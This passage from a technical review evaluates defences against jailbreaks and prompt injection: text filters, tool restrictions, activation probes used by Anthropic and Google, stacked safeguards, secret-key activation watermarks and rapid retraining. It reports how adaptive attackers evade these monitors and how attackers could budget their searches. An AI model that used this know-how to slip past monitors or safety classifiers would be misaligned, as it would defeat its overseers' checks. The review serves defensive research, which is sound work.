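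The difference was greatest in banking, where the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from zero to 56.2%. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded there 67.4% of the time, so the filter stopped only about one in six of the attacks that would have worked. In the travel suite, the rate against PIGuard rose to only 8.6%.

Ma and colleagues suggest that such defences detect superficial features of the standard attacks instead of malicious intent. Their breakdown by type of task fits that explanation. PIGuard's adaptive ASR was 17.3% when the request specified exactly what the agent should do, and 54.2% when the request left the action to the text the agent read, such as asking it to complete everything on a to-do list.

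On open tasks, a malicious item can look like ordinary data, so a filter that looks for text resembling an injected instruction has little to detect. This accounts for only part of the gap between open and fully specified tasks. Without a defence, the static attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on open tasks and 43.3% on fully specified ones, a ratio of about two to one. With PIGuard, the ratio is about three to one.

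Filters can also protect an agent by making it less useful. PIGuard lowered clean utility from 65.8% to 44.5%, though it was designed to reduce false alarms. CAD had a much lower attack success rate under adaptive attacks, and its clean utility was 13 points higher than PIGuard's, so its advantage doesn't come from deleting more.

However, the ranking depends on the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive ASR was 4.8% for PIGuard and 10.5% for CAD, compared with 33.3% without a defence. But PIGuard's clean utility was only 33.8%, against 51.6% for CAD. On the Slack tasks, CAD let through 22.9% of adaptive attacks. A change of agent can change the ASR even though CAD scores sentences the same way for every agent.

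Some alternatives to detectors need no attack examples. Progent, for instance, limits which tools an agent may use, based on the user's request, rather than trying to recognise attacks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, its ASR was 7.9% for static attacks and 7.8% for adaptive ones. The adaptive rate was about the same as CAD's, and Progent's clean utility, at 62.0%, was slightly higher. On AgentDyn, Progent's adaptive ASR was 8.2%, but the agent completed only 6.7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 36.7% with CAD. Restricting tools may therefore be a better first step than training a detector on evasions if the agent's duties are predictable, but a detector leaves an agent with open-ended duties far more able to work.

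### Probes on the model's own activations

We have less usable evidence about adversarial training for probes in the strict sense. To evade a text filter, an attacker has to change the vectors the filter's encoder produces, while to evade a probe, the attacker has to change the activations of the model under attack and still get that model to comply. This might make a probe harder to evade than CAD, or easier if the same disguise both gets the model to comply and keeps the probe from detecting the attack.

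*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that attackers with full access cut the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0%, although evading monitors lowered the model's performance on a complex task.

A more recent paper, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026), reported mixed results, but Mitra later wrote that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported. They are therefore not evidence for or against attack-trained probes. Mitra trained a probe on one family of attacks and read the activations while the model produced the first few tokens of its answer, instead of at the end of the prompt. The paper reported that the probe caught 100%, 100% and 65% of attacks from three adaptive strategies on Llama, and none of the adaptive attacks on Mistral. Detection of new templates reportedly depended on which layer the probe read.

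One theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments, so the note doesn't undermine it. A defence that intervenes only when the activation at one layer looks different from benign activations can't stop an attack whose activation at that layer looks benign. Mitra applies this argument to defences that check the activation once and to those that check it again at each new token.

Almost by definition, any linear probe with a fixed threshold will score some activations below that threshold, however many attacks the developer adds to the training set. Adversarial training changes which activations those are. It hinders the attacker only if it makes it harder to find a prompt that scores below the threshold and still gets the model to do what the attacker wants. Derya and Sunar measured a large increase in that search effort for RTV, but RTV used no jailbreak examples.

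## How do these probes perform in deployed systems?

Google has deployed probes in Gemini, and Anthropic has built one into the safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both companies published their tests in January 2026. Anthropic's live tests cover a whole system, so they measure the probe's contribution only indirectly.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

The probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built scores the prompt and answer together while the model is still writing. Anthropic's previous system judged answers without their prompts, and attackers got past it with answers that looked harmless on their own. Such attacks can also make the model less accurate, which is the jailbreak tax described earlier. When the researchers applied two such attacks to a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

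This probe is attack-trained, because its training exchanges come from the same kind of synthetic pipeline as in Anthropic's 2025 study, including jailbreak templates. Each exchange has a single label, but a harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage. A probe that learned to flag such passages would stop many harmless conversations. Two changes to the training address this problem.

1. **Smoothing.** The probe's score at each token is the average of its raw scores over the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4. The probability of harm is then 20%, whereas the single token would have given over 99.9%.
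2. **Weighting.** The penalty at each position counts in proportion to e^z, where z is the smoothed score there. Suppose three positions score −4, −4 and 2. The third gets 99.5% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore call the opening harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the penalty falls on the one false alarm.

Once trained, the probe uses a running average like the one in the 2025 study, which requires storing only one number.

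The probe scores every exchange, and those above a threshold go to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag.

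This arrangement depends heavily on the probe, since exchanges that score below the threshold never reach the classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in 2025 that a two-stage system could be easier to attack for this reason. Their red-teamers (people hired or invited to attack a system) did not know about the probes, and the researchers cautioned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is part of the model being attacked.

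#### The static test

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first ran a static test of their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, all from people whose attacks were not in the training data. This guards against the probe scoring well by recognizing the habits of people it was trained on, but different people may still have used the same techniques.

With each detector's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, slightly higher than against the Haiku classifier and lower than against a classifier a third of Haiku's size. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which would not show up in the WildChat refusal rate.

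Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's gave better protection than either alone, and better than averaging the two classifiers' scores. The likely reason is that the probe and the classifier ranked the attacks less similarly (by Spearman's rank correlation) than the two classifiers did, even though all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weights for each average on the test set itself, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

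#### The live test

The live red-teaming was adaptive, since participants could see the protected model's responses and revise their attacks. They had only black-box access, so they could not see the probe's scores. Rewards went up to $35,000. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

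| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

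The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe, and only one of them found a high-risk vulnerability. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is about $174,000 for one success. The person who found it reported spending 30 hours, so a skilled attacker might need far less time than the group spent. Nobody found an attack that answered all eight questions in the required detail.

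The saving in computing is much clearer than the gain in robustness. If the system with the probe were as vulnerable as the one above it in the table, 198,000 queries would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would reveal one or none about 12% of the time. The systems are also hard to compare because they guarded different models, Anthropic changed half of the target questions between campaigns, and their thresholds led them to refuse different shares of traffic.

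Bounty hunters' failure to find an attack is also limited evidence that a system is secure. Participants found no attack that got answers to all eight questions from the two-classifier system, which had no probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also found that ordinary software bugs could let attacks through, however good the classifier was.

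The live test shows that attacking the full system by hand takes a lot of effort. Anthropic would have to repeat the test with a probe trained on plain requests to find out whether the jailbreak examples contributed to that, and it has not published such a comparison.

### Google's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues came close to testing the other kind of probe. Their probes are trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the training data contained no jailbreak templates. It consisted of 1,928 short harmful requests, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 conversations that turned harmful over several turns.

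The probes' main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000. A linear probe that averaged across all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts.

Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt keeps a short harmful request from being averaged away, but it also gives long harmless prompts many more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each position in a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 59% of the time. The probe has to ignore isolated high scores while still detecting short harmful passages.

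Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that passes each activation through a small neural network. It then takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, with weights learned in training, and uses the highest average. The table compares this probe with the alternatives. "Attention" means that the probe learns how much weight to give each token.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
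|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

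Training on long prompts solved the length problem but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The selected probe did almost as well on long prompts without the extra compute. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, also searched for a better design. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that performed about as well overall as the selected one.

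The column for known jailbreaks is the most relevant to attack training. The selected probe missed only 2.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 8.6% of plain harmful requests, even though its training data contained no jailbreak templates. The linear probe that averaged all tokens missed 70.5% of jailbreaks. A better way of combining tokens may therefore help more than attack examples do, though the training settings suited the larger probes and the linear one may have done better with different settings.

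The same probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, in which a language model had disguised the request as part of a different text. Testing the probe only on known wrappers would have given a very misleading estimate of its strength.

The attacking model wrote each prompt in the rewritten set in one attempt, although Kramár and colleagues call the set "adaptive red teaming". They first tried an attacker that revised its prompts over ten rounds, using feedback on whether they got past the detector and obtained a harmful answer, but repeating the first round ten times worked better. An adaptive attacker that gains nothing from feedback is weak, so neither version shows how the probe would perform against a capable attacker.

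Adding a second stage, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged only the prompts the probe was unsure about, helped here too. One such combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The error bars overlap at most settings, so the saving is again more certain than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues say their work does not fully solve the problems of jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. These figures come from their research datasets, not from Gemini's live traffic.

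### When a probe adds to other safeguards

An operator who already has a classifier needs to know how often the probe catches attacks that the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier lets through 3% of attempts, so an attacker needs about 33 attempts on average to get one through. A probe that catches 90% of all attacks would raise this to about 333 if its misses were independent of the classifier's. If it catches only 20% of the attacks that get past the classifier, the attacker needs about 42.

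Alotaibi and Ahmed state the general relationship. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that an attack gets past each of two safeguards, and let ρ be the correlation between the two events. When both safeguards see the same input, the chance that it gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% when ρ is zero, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1, which is no better than one safeguard alone.

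Measuring ρ is difficult because the formula applies only when both safeguards see the same prompts. If a tester attacks each safeguard separately, the result shows only whether attackers can get the same harmful requests past both. Some requests are easy to get answered whatever the safeguard, and this alone produces a correlation, such as the 0.62 between runs on the undefended model. None of the 21 pairs among Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level, so a high correlation in such a test doesn't show that two detectors share a blind spot.

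They next gave every safeguard the same 800 adversarial prompts. The guard model blocked 786. A linear probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B blocked 30, and one on an early layer blocked none. The middle-layer probe had blocked 89% of plain harmful requests, so it would have looked like a useful second check in a test without an adaptive attacker.

The last test was an adaptive attack on whole combinations of safeguards. The prediction in the table is the share of requests that got past every safeguard in a combination when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked them one at a time. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time.

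| Safeguards | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and a prompt urging refusal | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Combining the two probes gave no measurable protection. The six weaker safeguards together did somewhat better than the best one alone, but less well than expected from testing each one separately. With the guard model included, too little room for improvement remained to tell whether the other safeguards helped.

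All seven safeguards together also left 83% of a set of benign requests unanswered, compared with 8% for the model alone. With only the middle-layer probe, 26% went unanswered, even though Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the probe's threshold to block 1% of a different set of benign requests.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's finding that its probe and classifier make different mistakes, because Anthropic tested attacks that weren't aimed at the probe, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker knew the safeguards. Anthropic's probe also read every layer of a much stronger model and had far more training data. The target model mattered even within Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, where a middle-layer probe retrained for Llama-2 blocked 49% of the optimised prompts, compared with none on Vicuna. But a low correlation between a probe and a classifier on old attacks doesn't show that the probe will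 catch what the classifier misses once attackers know about both.

### Keeping the decision rule secret

An attacker who can copy a detector can test attacks on the copy without the provider seeing. Keeping a probe's weights secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker who trains their own probe on similar data is likely to find a similar direction.

In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) choose a direction at random and train the model to use it.

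1. A secret key generates a random direction for each of several layers.
2. Fine-tuning pushes the model's activations towards those directions when it writes a harmful answer and away from them when it writes a harmless one. A penalty for changing the model's predictions keeps its behaviour close to the original.
3. For each token of a new answer, the detector adds up the cosine similarities between the activations and the secret directions. It averages these sums over the answer, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold.

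Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. An attacker can follow the same steps with another key, but an answer that avoids the resulting direction won't necessarily avoid the original one.

The training data consisted of harmful and benign exchanges from a public collection. Aremu and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the same data and layers for comparison. They tested the watermark, the probe and two guard models against AutoDAN. In the adaptive version, the attacker could also practise on a substitute detector, which was another probe for attacks on the probe and a watermark with a different key for attacks on the watermark. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each detector missed at a 1% false-positive rate.

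| Detector | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% | 68% |

Practising on a substitute probe helped the attacker against the ordinary probe, as one would expect if the two probes had learned similar directions. But practising with the wrong key left the attacker worse off against the watermark. Practising on four keys didn't help either. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate attacks got past all four, and six of those 16 also got past a fifth key.

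Aremu and colleagues conclude that the watermark more than halves evasion by adaptive attackers, but an attacker is free not to adapt. If each method is judged by the higher of its miss rates with and without adaptation, the watermark still misses about two-thirds of harmful answers, 20 to 25 percentage points fewer than the alternatives. That improvement is useful but much smaller than the one against adaptive attackers alone. On another attack family, the ordinary probe missed 33% of harmful answers, while the watermark missed 46%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the secret key, since the watermark involved fine-tuning the model and the probe did not.

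The attacker in this study never learned whether the detector had flagged an answer. That assumption suits a provider who reviews flagged conversations later, but not one who blocks them immediately, because the attacker can learn something about the real key from each refusal. With the correct key to practise on, the attacker could select answers that evaded the detector every time. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the deployed detector.

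A provider who wants this protection must therefore let some flagged answers through, which may be unacceptable when a single answer could do serious harm. The model also loses some capability. Average scores on seven benchmarks changed by +0.1 to −2.2 percentage points, with the largest loss in programming. Changing a leaked key would require fine-tuning the model again, whereas replacing a probe doesn't change the model.

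Randomness that changes from one query to the next, however, can help the attacker. Kramár and colleagues point out that if a system sometimes lets a prompt through by chance, an attacker can resend it until it gets through. They note that their best operating point needs only fixed thresholds.

### Retraining after each attack

The other defence is to accept that some attacks will succeed and retrain quickly. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues tested this with one example of each jailbreak strategy. They used a language model to generate many similar attacks from each example, then fine-tuned an input classifier on them. Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks like the examples and more than 15 on a less similar set. The smaller reduction on the second set is what one would expect if part of the benefit came from recognising the examples' signatures.

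How much retraining a probe costs the attacker depends on how long the attacker takes to find a jailbreak and how long the provider takes to block it. Suppose an attacker spends 30 hours finding a jailbreak, at $100 an hour, and then gets ten answers an hour until the provider blocks it. The attacker then starts another search. The 30 hours comes from Anthropic's live test, and the other figures are invented.

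| Time to find each jailbreak | Time until the provider blocks it | Share of time with a working jailbreak | Search cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 168 hours | 85% | $1.79 |
| 30 hours | 12 hours | 29% | $25 |
| 60 hours | 12 hours | 17% | $50 |
| 10 hours | 12 hours | 55% | $8.33 |

If the defender responds in half a day instead of a week, each answer costs the attacker 14 times as much, even if the retrained probe learns only the old wrapper. If the probe also catches similar attacks, the attacker's next search takes longer, as in the third row. In the last row, the search is shorter because the attacker adapts the old jailbreak instead of starting again. This case is realistic, since FAR.AI observed that providers patch widely shared prompts while the underlying mechanisms keep working.

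An attacker who looks for the next jailbreak while still using the current one does better. If each search takes 30 hours and the defender takes 168 hours to respond, the attacker always has a working jailbreak. Cutting the response time to 12 hours reduces that to 40% of the time. Someone who needs only eight answers can get them in the first hour of use, before any realistic patch. Retraining is therefore most useful against sustained or widely shared misuse, while the length of the first search matters far more against a single catastrophic request.

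The provider's response time includes the time it takes to notice the attack. Retraining a probe on attacks it already flagged usually adds little, and the attacks it missed raise no alert. The provider needs another way to find those, such as a second classifier, a review of accounts or a bounty programme that pays people to report attacks that worked. The new examples also have to differ from the old ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges and found that adding more did not improve it.

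A shrinking list of successful attacks can be misleading for the same reason. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (October 2026) trains the language model instead of a detector, and its pool of training attacks shrank from 5,784 to 11. The paper keeps this result separate from its evaluation on held-out attacks. A provider that retrains a probe should likewise test it on attacks left out of the retraining.

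Each retrained probe needs a new threshold, set on recent benign traffic. It also needs to be tested again on the older attack families, since adding one family to the training data can reduce detection of others, as it did for MTK on Mistral. Training a linear probe takes so little compute that these checks, not training, may determine how quickly a provider can respond.
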